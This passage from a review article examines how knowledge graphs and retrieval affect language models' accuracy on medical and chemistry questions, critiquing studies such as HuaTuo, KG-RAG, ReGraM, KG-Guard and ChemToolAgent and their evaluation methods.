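Nobody counted the false statements, so these scores don't measure how often the models made errors. An answer with one harmless mistake and an answer with none could both get a 3 for usability. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the knowledge graph. That would require comparing HuaTuo with LLaMA fine-tuned on 8,000 Chinese medical questions and answers that the same OpenAI model wrote without using CMeKG. Besides facts, HuaTuo's training gave it practice in Chinese, medical vocabulary and a helpful style of answering, and any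 of these could have raised its ratings.

### HuaTuo on medical exams

Other groups soon tested HuaTuo on exam questions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) used questions from China's medical licensing exam. HuaTuo got 12.9% right, compared with 0.4% for LLaMA, 8.5% for Alpaca, 26.3% for ChatGLM and 61.6% for GPT-4. HuaTuo did better than the other two LLaMA models, but its score was below what random guessing would get. Nearly all the questions have one right answer among at most five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

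A model that scores below the level of guessing is usually failing to answer in the required form, and LLaMA, at 0.4%, almost certainly was. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on other questions from the same exam, which should largely remove this problem. HuaTuo rose to 28.6% and LLaMA to 18.3%. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on general conversations, reached 27.3% with no medical graph, so HuaTuo's lead over LLaMA is weak evidence of a lasting benefit from the graph.

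HuaTuo did no better in later evaluations. It averaged 20.3% on *CMB* (2023), a set of Chinese medical exams with 11,200 test questions. In the HuatuoGPT-II paper, Chen and colleagues report that it scored 21.1% across past licensing exams. Both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

*CMB* also includes 208 open questions about 74 real cases, where models write an answer instead of picking a letter. GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 5, giving HuaTuo an average of 2.55 and ChatGPT 4.53. *CMB* concludes that HuaTuo's training had not improved its ability to hold a medical consultation. GPT-4's marking is more credible here than it was for ChemCrow, because its ranking of 11 models correlated at 0.93 with that of three annotators with medical training.

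HuaTuo is a small model from 2023, and a stronger base model would do far better on all these exams. Still, the results are evidence that training on 8,000 pairs from a knowledge graph did not give HuaTuo broad medical knowledge.

### The same team adds a lookup

In September 2023 the Harbin team published *Knowledge-tuning Large Language Models with Structured Medical Knowledge Bases* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which trained models to consult a record in a medical knowledge base before answering. In the paper's example, a user asks how to treat a five-year-old with an ear infection. The model first writes the entity, "Pediatric Acute Otitis Media", and then the attribute it needs, "Treatment Plan". A program fetches the matching record, which mentions observation and antibiotics such as amoxicillin, and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes its answer.

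Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. Here it has four parts:

*L* = *L*(entity) + *L*(attribute) + *L*(answer with record) + *L*(answer without record)

The first two parts train the model to search, and the third trains it to use the results. The last part trains it to answer without a record, in case the search fails.

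The team built 7,449 question-answer pairs from CMeKG and a set of clinical guidelines, and this time medical experts checked and corrected them. The team also trained the same base models on the questions and answers alone, without any lookup, as a control that the HuaTuo experiment lacked. Two medical professionals rated answers to 200 test questions on a scale of 1 to 3. "Bloom" and "Alpaca" in the table are models of about 7 billion parameters that had already had some training in Chinese.

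| Version | Bloom: helpful | Bloom: harmless | Alpaca: helpful | Alpaca: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| Trained on the pairs only | 1.81 | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| Trained to look up records | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| Same, when it found the right record | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.63 | 2.59 |

Training on the pairs alone made almost no difference, while the lookup raised every score substantially. HuaTuo had also been trained on pairs, so this is probably the best evidence on whether that approach works, and it suggests that it doesn't.

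One test question is when to suspect that scarring has blocked the stomach's outlet. The record lists vomiting in the afternoon and at night, and pain at night and after meals. Before training on the pairs, Bloom's answer included black stools and jaundice, both wrong. After training, it still listed jaundice, along with heartburn, belching and other general digestive complaints. With the lookup, its answer kept mostly to the pain and vomiting in the record.

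The same example shows that some of the training text came from outside the graph. ChatGPT wrote the model answer from the record but added weight loss and a swollen abdomen, which the record doesn't mention. These additions are correct, but they came from ChatGPT's parametric knowledge, and a wrong one could have entered the data the same way.

The ratings somewhat overstate the benefit of the lookup, because Wang and colleagues asked the raters to judge helpfulness against the relevant medical record and not by their own medical knowledge. This gave an advantage to a model that had read the record, and a model that repeated a false record could have scored well. The scores therefore measure agreement with the record more than factual accuracy.

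The lookup also failed often. Bloom found the right record for 71.4% of the questions and Alpaca for 67.0%. If Bloom had the same success rate on the 200 rated questions, its answers averaged about 1.6 for helpfulness when it did not find the right record, below the base model's 1.82. Wrong records may have made these answers worse, or the questions that were hard to look up may also have been hard to answer.

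Bloom learned to search from few examples. After training on 200, it named the right entity 80.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% after training on the full set, and it could also handle entities absent from its training data. Facts don't generalise in this way, because learning the treatment for one disease gives a model little help with the treatment for another. A small training set may therefore be more useful for teaching a model to use a database than for teaching it the database's contents.

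### Training and retrieval from the same vocabulary

A more recent comparison uses a much larger source, the US National Library of Medicine's Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026) turned the UMLS into a graph of 3.4 million concepts and 34.2 million relations. They then compared training on this graph with graph retrieval, which adds relevant triples to the prompt when a question is asked.

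For the training half, the researchers wrote the graph out as about 100 million words of text, including definitions and stilted sentences such as "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus." They continued pretraining two older models, BERT and BioBERT, on this text by hiding some words and training the models to fill them in. BERT had previously been trained on general text, and BioBERT had also been trained on a large body of biomedical papers. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on practice questions from each test. For the retrieval half, they used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and left its weights unchanged.

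Both tests consist of biomedical research questions. PubMedQA has 500 test questions, each answered yes, no or maybe, and BioASQ has 140 yes-or-no questions.

| Model and method | PubMedQA before | PubMedQA after | BioASQ before | BioASQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the graph | 50.7% | 53.0% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| BioBERT, trained on the graph | 52.8% | 54.2% | 79.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3, graph retrieval | 51.2% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

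The final scores can't show whether retrieval or training is better, because the two methods use different base models. Klila and colleagues present the comparison as controlled because both methods draw on the same version of UMLS. But Llama 3, which was used for retrieval, is a much larger and newer model that writes text, while BERT and BioBERT only classify the answers and had already been trained on similar questions. It is fairer to compare each model with its own starting point. By that measure, retrieval helped Llama 3 about as much as training helped BERT, and more than training helped BioBERT.

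The differences are small. With retrieval, Llama answered 16 more questions correctly on PubMedQA and seven more on BioASQ. It then beat the graph-trained BioBERT on PubMedQA by one question. About 55% of PubMedQA's expert-labelled questions have the answer "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would have slightly outscored every system in the table.

Llama's baseline score also looks too low. In the HuatuoGPT-o1 paper, Chen and colleagues report 75.2% on PubMedQA for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, without a graph. Different prompts or model versions could explain the gap, as could giving the model the abstract each question is based on. The difference between the two test setups is far larger than the 3-point gain from adding the graph, and that gain may not carry over to a stronger baseline.

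### Forgetting, correcting and tracing

BioBERT's loss on BioASQ may be an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses some of what it learned earlier when it is trained on new material. In the HuatuoGPT-II paper, Chen and colleagues explain that the problem gets worse when the new material differs greatly from the old. Lists of UMLS relations look very different from the research papers BioBERT was first trained on. Klila and colleagues suggest instead that BioBERT had already learned from so much biomedical text that the graph had little to add, but that would explain a small gain, not a loss. The drop was only about six questions, though, and the researchers did not test for forgetting directly.

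One way to limit forgetting is to mix old and new kinds of material during training. For HuatuoGPT-II, Chen and colleagues rewrote medical documents as questions and answers, so that they had the same form as ordinary conversations, and then trained on both together. The chance that the next example comes from source *i* is

*P*(*i*) = *nᵢ* × 2^*kᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* (*nⱼ* × 2^*kⱼ*)

where *nᵢ* is the number of unused examples left in that source and *kᵢ* is its priority. Raising a source's priority by one doubles the chance of drawing each of its examples. The medical documents have higher priority, so they dominate early on, and conversations gradually take over as the documents run out. In a separate experiment, the documents were English medical textbooks, and practice exam questions took the place of conversations. Training on both together scored 48.6% on the exam, compared with 46.2% for learning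 from the textbooks first and the practice questions afterwards. Less forgetting is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the experiment measured only the final score.

Graph retrieval avoids this problem because it does not change the weights. It also makes corrections much easier. If someone removed the tuberculosis drugs from the metformin record, a retrieval system would use the corrected record for the next question. HuaTuo's developers would have to find and rewrite any affected training pairs and then retrain the model, preferably from the original LLaMA, since further training might not erase what it had already learned. Klila and colleagues list easy updating among the advantages of retrieval, though they did not test it.

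Retrieval has a disadvantage when the source contains an unnoticed error. Every question about metformin's ingredients could bring the faulty record into the prompt, whereas a trained model might not have been trained on that record or might not have retained it. But retrieval also makes the error possible to trace, because the knowledge-tuned models can display the record behind an answer, and a pharmacist would quickly see what was wrong with it. HuaTuo's answers have no link to their source. Even a reader who knew that the facts came from CMeKG might have had trouble checking them, because the developer of the copy on Ecosyste.ms wrote in January 2023 that the CMeKG website was no longer accessible.

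Seeing a source helps only if someone judges whether it supports the answer. Klila and colleagues give the example of a BioASQ question about whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis. Llama answered no on its own and yes with the graph. The test counts yes as correct, and the researchers present the retrieved path as evidence that a user can inspect. The path runs from ibudilast to an entry called "CTRP Terminology" and from there to multiple sclerosis. It means only that both terms appear in the same vocabulary list, so it would have looked the same if the drug had no effect.

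## Benchmark tests of models that query a knowledge graph

The Harbin team's later models and Klila and colleagues' Llama 3 fetched medical facts while answering. Other groups have tested similar systems on larger sets of questions with known answers, which can measure error rates better than ChemCrow's 14 tasks. But test designers often take the questions from a knowledge graph, and some use the same graph to decide which answers are wrong.

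### Two ways to look up a fact

Suppose a doctor asks which drugs are contraindicated in multiple sclerosis, meaning that patients with the disease should not take them. A medical graph might hold the answer as triples of the form (drug, *contraindication*, multiple sclerosis). There are two common ways to retrieve these triples.

In the first, the model writes a formal query in a database language such as Cypher or SPARQL, and the database executes it. Pusch and Conrad (2024), in *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering*, use this question as an example. Their system gives the model the question and the graph's schema, which lists the types of entity and relation in the graph. A typical model might then write:

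`MATCH (d:pathway {name:"multiple sclerosis"})-[:contraindication]->(dr:drug) RETURN dr;`

Round brackets enclose entities, square brackets enclose the relation between them, and the arrow gives its direction. This query has three mistakes. It treats multiple sclerosis as a biological pathway, its arrow runs from the disease to the drug although the graph stores the relation the other way round, and it asks for each drug's whole database record when the doctor only wants the name. Either of the first two mistakes would make the database return nothing, even though the graph contains the answer. Pusch and Conrad wrote a program that checks each query against the schema and repairs it:

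`MATCH (d:disease {name:"multiple sclerosis"})<-[:contraindication]-(dr:drug) RETURN dr.name;`

The database now returns every matching drug, and a model turns the list into a sentence.

The second way is graph retrieval, which needs no query. Software matches "multiple sclerosis" to the graph entry with the most similar embedding and fetches the triples around it, which may cover genes, symptoms, treatments and contraindications. It then adds only the triples closest in meaning to the whole question to the prompt, and the model has to pick out the contraindicated drugs from them.

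A correct query returns a complete list and can follow a chain of several relations, but one wrong symbol can make it return nothing. Similarity search handles unusual spellings and synonyms, but it may miss some of the relevant triples. Such an omission would be dangerous in a list of contraindicated drugs, because a doctor can't tell from the list that one is missing.

Pusch and Conrad tested query writing on 50 questions about part of PrimeKG, a public graph of diseases, drugs, genes and related entities. With the repair program, GPT-4 Turbo's queries returned the expected result for 47 questions and GPT-4o's for 40. Queries from the best open model, a version of Llama 3, did so for 23 (46%), and better prompts later raised its score to 74%. Most models did reasonably well when the answer was one relation, or "hop", away. Only GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate on questions with two or three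 hops, such as which pathways interact with the exposures that can lead to multiple sclerosis.

Those are 2024 models, and current ones should write better queries. The more lasting limitation is that Pusch and Conrad built each question from a path they knew existed in the graph, because they wanted to test the queries and not the graph's completeness. They also didn't ask the same models the questions without the graph. So the study measures how well models write queries, but despite its title, it can't show how much the graph reduced hallucinations.

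### KG-RAG and the SPOKE graph

Soman, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, did include a no-tool baseline. Their system, KG-RAG, uses similarity search on SPOKE, a graph with 42 million entities and 160 million relations from 41 biomedical databases. Most of SPOKE comes from curated experimental results and not from text mining. KG-RAG handles questions about diseases, in five steps:

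1. GPT-3.5 picks out the disease names in the question.
2. The software matches each name to the SPOKE disease with the most similar embedding. If GPT-3.5 found no disease, the software takes the five diseases closest to the whole question.
3. It fetches the triples attached to the disease and turns each into a sentence by a fixed rule, so that (hypertension, *associates*, VHL) becomes "Disease hypertension associates Gene VHL". It also adds the source of the triple.
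4. It discards most of these sentences. To survive, a sentence must have a similarity to the question of at least 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and must rank in the top quarter for that disease. For most tasks, no more than 150 sentences go forward.
5. The remaining sentences and the question go to the model, which writes the answer and can name the source of each fact.

Soman and colleagues compared KG-RAG with a standard query-writing tool on 100 questions about links between diseases and genes. KG-RAG retrieved the right facts for 97% of the questions, and the query tool did so for 75%. When the disease and gene names were put in lower case, KG-RAG stayed at 97% but the query tool fell to 0%, because it copied each name into its query exactly as typed and the database found no match for the lower-case names.

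The fall to 0% is a fault of that tool more than of query writing in general. A developer could fix it by matching names to the graph before the model writes the query. Still, the result shows that a trivial change can disable a grounded system even when the facts in its graph stay the same.

The 97% is also a score for retrieval, and giving a complete answer is harder. While tuning the system, Soman and colleagues had GPT-4 list the entities that answered a question and compared its list with the correct one. They divided the number of entities on both lists by the number on at least one, so a perfect list scores 1. The average was 0.67 for questions about one disease and 0.40 for questions about two.

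The main test used 306 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Correct without graph | Correct with graph | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (13B) | 31% | 53% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 79% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 74% | 19% |

The 71% boost for Llama-2 reported in the abstract is its gain of 22 points divided by its starting score of 31. Llama-2's errors fell from 69% to 47% of the questions, a cut of 32%. GPT-4's errors fell from 32% to 26%, a cut of 19%. Llama-2 had the largest relative gain in accuracy partly because it started only 11 points above random guessing. On 311 easier true/false questions, all three models began at 87% to 90% accuracy and finished at 94% or 95%, so the graph removed roughly half of their errors.

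GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on the multiple-choice test, and Soman and colleagues suggest that it was better at using the supplied facts. Their significance test overstates the evidence for this because it treats 1,000 random samples of 150 questions, all drawn from the same set, as separate experiments. With that method, any gap becomes highly significant if one draws enough samples. The actual gap was about 15 questions, which could be due to chance.

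It is also unclear how much the questions overlap with the graph. The 100 retrieval questions came from SPOKE. The multiple-choice questions came from two other biomedical data collections, Monarch and ROBOKOP, and the true/false questions from DisGeNET, MONDO and SemMedDB. Soman and colleagues call these sources external, but their article doesn't list SPOKE's 41 databases, so readers can't use it to check for direct overlap. Some indirect overlap is likely because such collections draw on the same public data. DisGeNET, for instance, combines data from curated databases, a catalogue of genetic studies and the scientific literature.

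Overlap would not invalidate the result, since a lookup can only return facts in the graph, but it would limit the gains to questions SPOKE can answer. A researcher's questions may often fall outside SPOKE, especially if they concern recent findings.

### Hallucination measured against the graph

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) describes a newer test that covers five graphs of drugs, brain regions and mental processes. Five models answered 150 questions, once from what they had learned in training and once by writing a query to the graph. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the graph's answer exactly. The table gives the percentage correct without the graph and then with it.

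| Model | One hop (50 questions) | Several hops (70) | Broader reasoning (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92 → 95 | 80 → 88 | 78 → 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88 → 90 | 68 → 72 | 65 → 70 |
| Llama 3 | 85 → 88 | 55 → 55 | 52 → 50 |
| Qwen | 83 → 86 | 54 → 54 | 50 → 48 |
| BioGPT | 78 → 80 | 40 → 45 | 38 → 42 |

With the knowledge graph, GPT-5.1's error rate over all 150 questions fell from about 16% to 10%, while Llama 3 and Qwen improved by less than one percentage point. The graph made no difference for Llama 3 and Qwen on multi-hop questions, where it is expected to help most.

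Badly written queries explain much of this. For Llama 3, 87% of the queries were valid, but only 72% returned the same result as the reference query. In roughly one case in seven, the database ran the query without an error message but returned the wrong facts. For BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, this happened in about one case in four. A user would find these errors hard to notice, because every fact in the answer comes from the graph.

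The exact scores deserve some caution because 95% and several other figures in the table don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 50. They could be averages over repeated runs, but the paper doesn't describe any.

The paper's measure of hallucination has a more basic problem. If *N* is the number of questions, the formula is

hallucination rate = (number of answers with at least one claim that is not in the graph) / *N*

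Without the graph, the rate ranged from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. Sarabadani and colleagues conclude that using the graph reduced the rate substantially, but they don't report the rates with the graph.

This reasoning is circular. When a model answers by querying a graph, its claims come from the graph, so they will rarely count as hallucinations under this definition, whether or not they are true. If the ungrounded model makes a true statement that the graph lacks, such as a side effect discovered last year, that counts as a hallucination. If the graph were CMeKG, which has a faulty metformin record, a model that listed tuberculosis drugs as ingredients of metformin would pass. One of the five graphs in this test was built with language models, so it may contain their errors too. A fair measure has to check both models' answers against something independent of the graph, such as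 current guidelines or an expert's judgement.

#### ReGraM's inconsistency score

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraM*, measured hallucination differently. Their system limits the model to a small region of PrimeKG, on the theory that irrelevant triples lead multi-step reasoning astray. It first splits a question into at most three smaller ones. For each of these, it picks 15 triples one at a time, taking the triple *t* with the highest value of

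0.7 × *S*(*q*, *t*) × *w* − 0.3 × max *S*(*t*, *t′*)

Here *S* is the similarity between two texts, *q* is the smaller question, and *w* is a weight for the type of relation, so drug relations count more in a question about treatment. The last term is the similarity between *t* and the closest triple already picked, and subtracting it stops the system from choosing the same fact in several wordings. If the region contains only part of the answer, the model may propose further triples, which a second model accepts or rejects. If it contains nothing relevant, the model answers from parametric knowledge and notes that the graph had no evidence.

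ReGraM's inconsistency score averaged 26.4 over seven sets of medical questions, compared with 46.2 for an earlier system, KGARevion. A language model assigns this score, and lower is better. The abstract describes this difference as a 42.9% reduction in hallucination rate. But both systems use the knowledge graph PrimeKG, so the result compares two ways of using a graph and doesn't show how much a graph helps a model that has none.

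Other results in the paper are much weaker. On the same short-answer questions, accuracy rose only from 31.5% to 36.0%, a 7% cut in wrong answers. On MedHallu, a separate hallucination test, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 90% to 89%. The inconsistency score may improve when answers are vaguer or closer to the reference without being right. Lee and colleagues recommend reading it as a relative measure because its value depends on the scoring model and the prompt.

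### Graphs compared with text search

A model that queries a knowledge graph may outperform a model with no lookup tool only because its prompt contains some relevant material. Ordinary text search also provides such material and is easier to set up. The useful comparison is therefore between a graph and text search over similar material.

*Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on STaRK-Prime, a test that combines PrimeKG's relations with a written description of each of its 129,000 entities. A typical question asks which gene is involved in vesicle transport, is located in the kinetochore and takes part in the antigen processing pathway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all the answers. The table shows how often the first entity it named was correct.

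| Material supplied to the model | First entity correct |
|---|---|
| Triples from PrimeKG only | 14% |
| Text descriptions plus a graph that software extracted from them | 56% |
| Text descriptions only | 61% |
| Text descriptions plus triples from PrimeKG | 64% |
| Text descriptions with each entity's direct relations written in | 70% |

Adding the relations to the text raised the score by 9 points, but searching them as a graph was less useful. The best method listed each entity's neighbours at the end of its description and then ran an ordinary text search, without any graph search. The scores are based on 109 questions, so the lead of 70% over 64% is only six questions, but graph search on its own did far too badly for chance to explain the result.

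The system's design explains part of that failure. It looked for the entities named in the question, went two hops out and retrieved at most 100 paths. A well-studied gene or disease can have far more connections than that, so the right path may not be among the 100. A better graph search would probably score higher than 14%.

Retrieving more didn't reliably improve the answers. In one version with a wider search, the retrieved material included 83.5% of the correct entities, but the model put only 47.9% of them in its answers. The correct entities it used appeared on average about a tenth of the way through the material, and those it missed appeared more than a third of the way through, so the model evidently paid less attention to later text. An agent whose searches found 94.4% of the correct entities named a correct one first in only 54% of cases, while a simpler agent that found 83.8%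 did so in 69%. A high retrieval score, such as KG-RAG's 97%, can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the final answers. Chen and colleagues didn't measure hallucination, so their results show how well the model chose entities, not whether the rest of what it wrote was true.

Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, did measure it. They built a system for staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, to search its logbooks, maintenance requests and technical documents. A language model extracted a graph from these records that links faults to their causes and repairs. For each question, the system runs a keyword search, an embedding search and a graph search, and gives each document *d* the score

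score(*d*) = Σ *w* / (60 + *r*)

The sum runs over the three searches, *r* is the document's rank in each, and *w* is that search's weight. The graph search has a weight of 0.5 for troubleshooting questions and 0.2 for simple factual ones. Another model reorders the top 50 documents before GPT-5.4 writes the answer.

Some versions also have a corrective loop. The software rates a draft answer by

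*s* = 0.4 × relevance + 0.3 × grounding + 0.3 × completeness − 0.05 × *n*

where *n* is the number of entities in the answer that it can't find in the graph. If *s* is below 0.4, or if too little of the evidence supports the draft, the system rewords the question and searches again, up to twice. The last term treats the graph as complete, as Sarabadani and colleagues' measure does, but here it only costs a draft a few hundredths of a point.

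The researchers tested five versions on 50 questions. Recall is the share of essential facts from the reference answer that appeared in the system's answer. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that a Claude model judged to be unsupported by the retrieved evidence.

| Version | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 63.8% | 11.2% |
| Keyword and embedding search | 65.5% | 9.4% |
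| Same, with corrective loop | 66.1% | 7.9% |
| Keyword, embedding and graph search | 69.1% | 11.3% |
| Same, with corrective loop | 70.3% | 8.7% |

The full system had the best recall, and the graph version without a loop had the most hallucinations, although only 0.1 points more than plain keyword search. Comparing versions that differ only in the graph is more informative. Adding the graph raised recall by 3.6 points without the loop and 4.2 with it, and raised hallucinations by 1.9 points without the loop and 0.8 with it. A plausible explanation is that graph search retrieves more of the right records but also more loosely related ones, and the model invents details to connect them.

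With 50 questions, however, none of these differences in recall is statistically significant, and neither is the graph's effect on hallucinations. In a separate test on 19 questions, mostly chosen for difficulty, removing the graph from the full system slightly raised the hallucination rate, from 7.7% to 8.2%, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table. The questions may also favour text search, because GPT-5.4 wrote each question from a record in the collection, and the researchers kept a question only if a search could find that record. The graph should help most with faults whose explanation is scattered over several records, and Sainju and colleagues say that a larger study is needed to test this.

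The choice of model mattered far more than the graph. When the researchers kept the search the same and tried ten models for the final answer, the hallucination rate ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. A facility that wants fewer unsupported claims would probably gain more from comparing models than from building a graph.

### Errors and gaps in the graphs

In Chen and colleagues' test, answers were worse with the graph that software had extracted from the text than with the text alone. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason. Extraction software has to compress each sentence into triples and can lose a word that changes the meaning. From "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", a program may extract (Einstein, *won Nobel Prize for*, theory of relativity). A model that reads the original sentence can get this right, but one that is given only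 the triple will repeat the error and can cite a source for it.

Extraction also works on one passage at a time, so the triples may be inconsistent with each other. For example, a triple from one passage may list "unsupervised learning" as a branch of AI alongside language processing, although unsupervised learning is a technique used within such branches. Links like these can lead a search to irrelevant material. On a set of medical questions, Zhuang and colleagues rated the relevance of the retrieved text at 63% for plain text search and between 37% and 55% for graph methods, although some of the graph methods found more of the evidence. Their own system keeps the original sentences and uses a graph only to link passages that mention the same entity.

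Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, measured how common extraction errors are. Three language models extracted triples from a 2024 edition of Chinese diabetes guidelines, and experts checked a sample of 1,888. They found 859 of them wrong, or 45%:

| Type of error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The source contradicts the triple or doesn't support it | 500 | 58% |
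| Wrong or badly defined entity | 181 | 21% |
| Imprecise relation | 93 | 11% |
| Missing condition | 57 | 7% |
| Relation reversed | 28 | 3% |

A graph can be unreliable even when it comes from an authoritative source, such as these guidelines. Agreement between the models helped less than one might expect, because all three had extracted 82 of the wrong triples. As in the dulaglutide summary, the missing conditions turn a recommendation for one group of patients into a rule for everyone.

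A developer could delete every doubtful triple, but that would also remove many correct ones. Hu and colleagues instead keep most of them and attach a quality score to each:

*Q* = 0.3 × (fit with the schema) + 0.7 × (evidence)

Fit with the schema is high if the types of the entities and the relation belong together. The evidence score combines agreement between the models, the number of passages that contain the fact and whether a person has checked it. For each question, the system ranks the triples by 0.4 × *Q* + 0.6 × relevance. It then labels the triples in the prompt by reliability and adds an instruction not to present the weakest as definite. It also supplies passages from the guidelines.

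The score separates correct triples from wrong ones moderately well. Given one of each from the 2024 edition, it ranks the correct one higher about 75% of the time. Schema fit alone does this only 65% of the time, because a false triple can still fit the schema. For example, (Metformin, *treats*, tuberculosis) has a drug and a disease in the right places.

On 301 questions, the full system left out required facts in 5.3% of answers, compared with 16.3% for the same model without retrieval. Answers that conflicted with the graph or the guidelines fell from 16.3% to 2.7%. Most of the improvement in omissions came from retrieval, which lowered them to 8.3% without the quality score. Ranking by quality then lowered them to 5.0%, or about ten fewer questions. The reliability labels reduced conflicts from 4.7% to 2.7%, but this difference could be due to chance.

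This test favours the graph, because Hu and colleagues built the questions from paths in the graph and made sure that every necessary path was there. The model that wrote the answers, GLM-4-Plus, also judged them and had helped to extract the triples. The clinicians' ratings are more independent. Two diabetes specialists rated answers to 100 questions without knowing which system had written them, and gave the full system 4.68 out of 5 and the model without retrieval 4.21. That is good evidence that the combination of graph and guideline text improved the answers, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

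One example suggests why the text is worth keeping. When asked which drugs patients with hyperuricemia (high uric acid in the blood) should use with caution, the system retrieved triples about diuretics and niacin-type drugs. Only the guideline passage explained that patients with high uric acid should use the drug with caution, while it is contraindicated for those with gout.

All these errors arise by accident while people or programs build a graph, unlike the false entries that some researchers plant to test models. Gaps arise in the same way and can be just as misleading. By Lee and colleagues' measure, PrimeKG covered 68% of what was needed for questions about drugs but only 16% for those about diseases and symptoms. On short-answer questions from PubMedQA, where the graph had little relevant evidence, ReGraM scored 44.7%, compared with 53.5% for KGARevion.

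ReGraM also did slightly worse than KGARevion on questions whose correct answer was "none of the above", with a hallucination rate of 80% compared with 78%. Lee and colleagues explain that a model confined to a few triples tends to choose the most plausible option, even when none is right. A missing triple can mean that the relation doesn't exist or that nobody has recorded it, and most graphs don't distinguish the two.

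### Checking the answer against the graph

Even with a good graph, a model may pick the wrong entity from it. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, it could answer "Sydney", which is in the graph and linked to Australia, but not as its capital. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) gave the model Llama 4 Scout a relevant part of a graph and allowed it to answer only with entities in that part, or to reply that it didn't know. On three sets of test questions, between 46% and 63% of the responses were still wrong. The graphs were Freebase and Wikidata, which hold general knowledge, so the figures may not carry over to science, though this type of error surely does.

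KG-Guard is a small neural network for detecting such errors. It marks the entities in the retrieved part of the graph that the question mentions and those that the model gave as answers, and adds the question as an extra node. Each node is represented by a list of numbers, which the network repeatedly combines with those of neighbouring nodes, so that an answer's final numbers reflect the relations that connect it to the question. The network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong. It doesn't need access to the language model's internals, but it does need training examples with known right and wrong answers.

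The researchers report F1 scores of 82.0, 87.4 and 84.3 on the three sets. F1 is high only if the detector catches most of the wrong answers and raises few false alarms. Wrong answers were so common in the second and third sets that calling every answer wrong would have scored 83.5, so the results there are less impressive than they look. On the first set, calling every answer wrong would have scored only 65.9, and KG-Guard was clearly better. GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge with the graph in its prompt, scored at most 59.2 on that set and missed more than half of the wrong answers. A general language model thus seems to be a poor checker even with the evidence in its prompt.

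When KG-Guard flags an answer, the system identifies the entities that look wrong and prompts the model to try again. After up to five rounds, the share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 43% to 60% on the first set, 51% to 69% on the second and 45% to 62% on the third. Most of the gain came in the first round. Many questions still had a flagged answer after the fifth. In some of these, the correct entity may never have been retrieved, which KG-Guard cannot fix because each new attempt uses the same part of the graph.

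## Paired tests: the same model with and without tools

When Soman and colleagues connected GPT-4 to a knowledge graph, its score on multiple-choice questions rose from 68% to 74%. This gain could have come from correcting 6% of the answers and introducing no errors, or from correcting 16% and introducing errors in another 10%. A paired test can distinguish these cases if researchers compare the answers with and without tools question by question.

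### Specialised tasks and exam questions

In an early study, *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) compared models with and without tools on many kinds of chemistry question. They extended ChemCrow to 29 tools, of which 16 were new and six were improved versions of ChemCrow's own. The agent ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now obsolete, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern of results.

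The 14 specialised tasks came from the SMolInstruct dataset, with 50 questions per task. The exam questions came from three sets: 70 school and college questions from MMLU, 223 college calculation problems from SciBench, and 93 graduate-level questions from GPQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model alone, in ChemCrow, and in ChemToolAgent (CTA).

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in ChemCrow | GPT-4o in CTA | Claude alone | Claude in ChemCrow | Claude in CTA |
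|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 0 | 2 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Drug side effects | 44 | 36 | 70 | 62 | 32 | 68 |
| Reaction prediction | 12 | 72 | 78 | 22 | 70 | 80 |
| Retrosynthesis | 0 | 8 | 42 | 0 | 22 | 42 |
| MMLU chemistry | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| SciBench chemistry | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |

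ChemToolAgent's tools greatly improved performance on the specialised tasks. Without them, neither model correctly answered any of the retrosynthesis questions, which ask what ingredients could make a given molecule. On the exam questions, the tools lowered the score in five of six comparisons. The exception was Claude on SciBench, where the score rose from 60.7% to 65.9%. Yu and colleagues attribute this largely to Claude's frequent use of Python for the calculations in that set.

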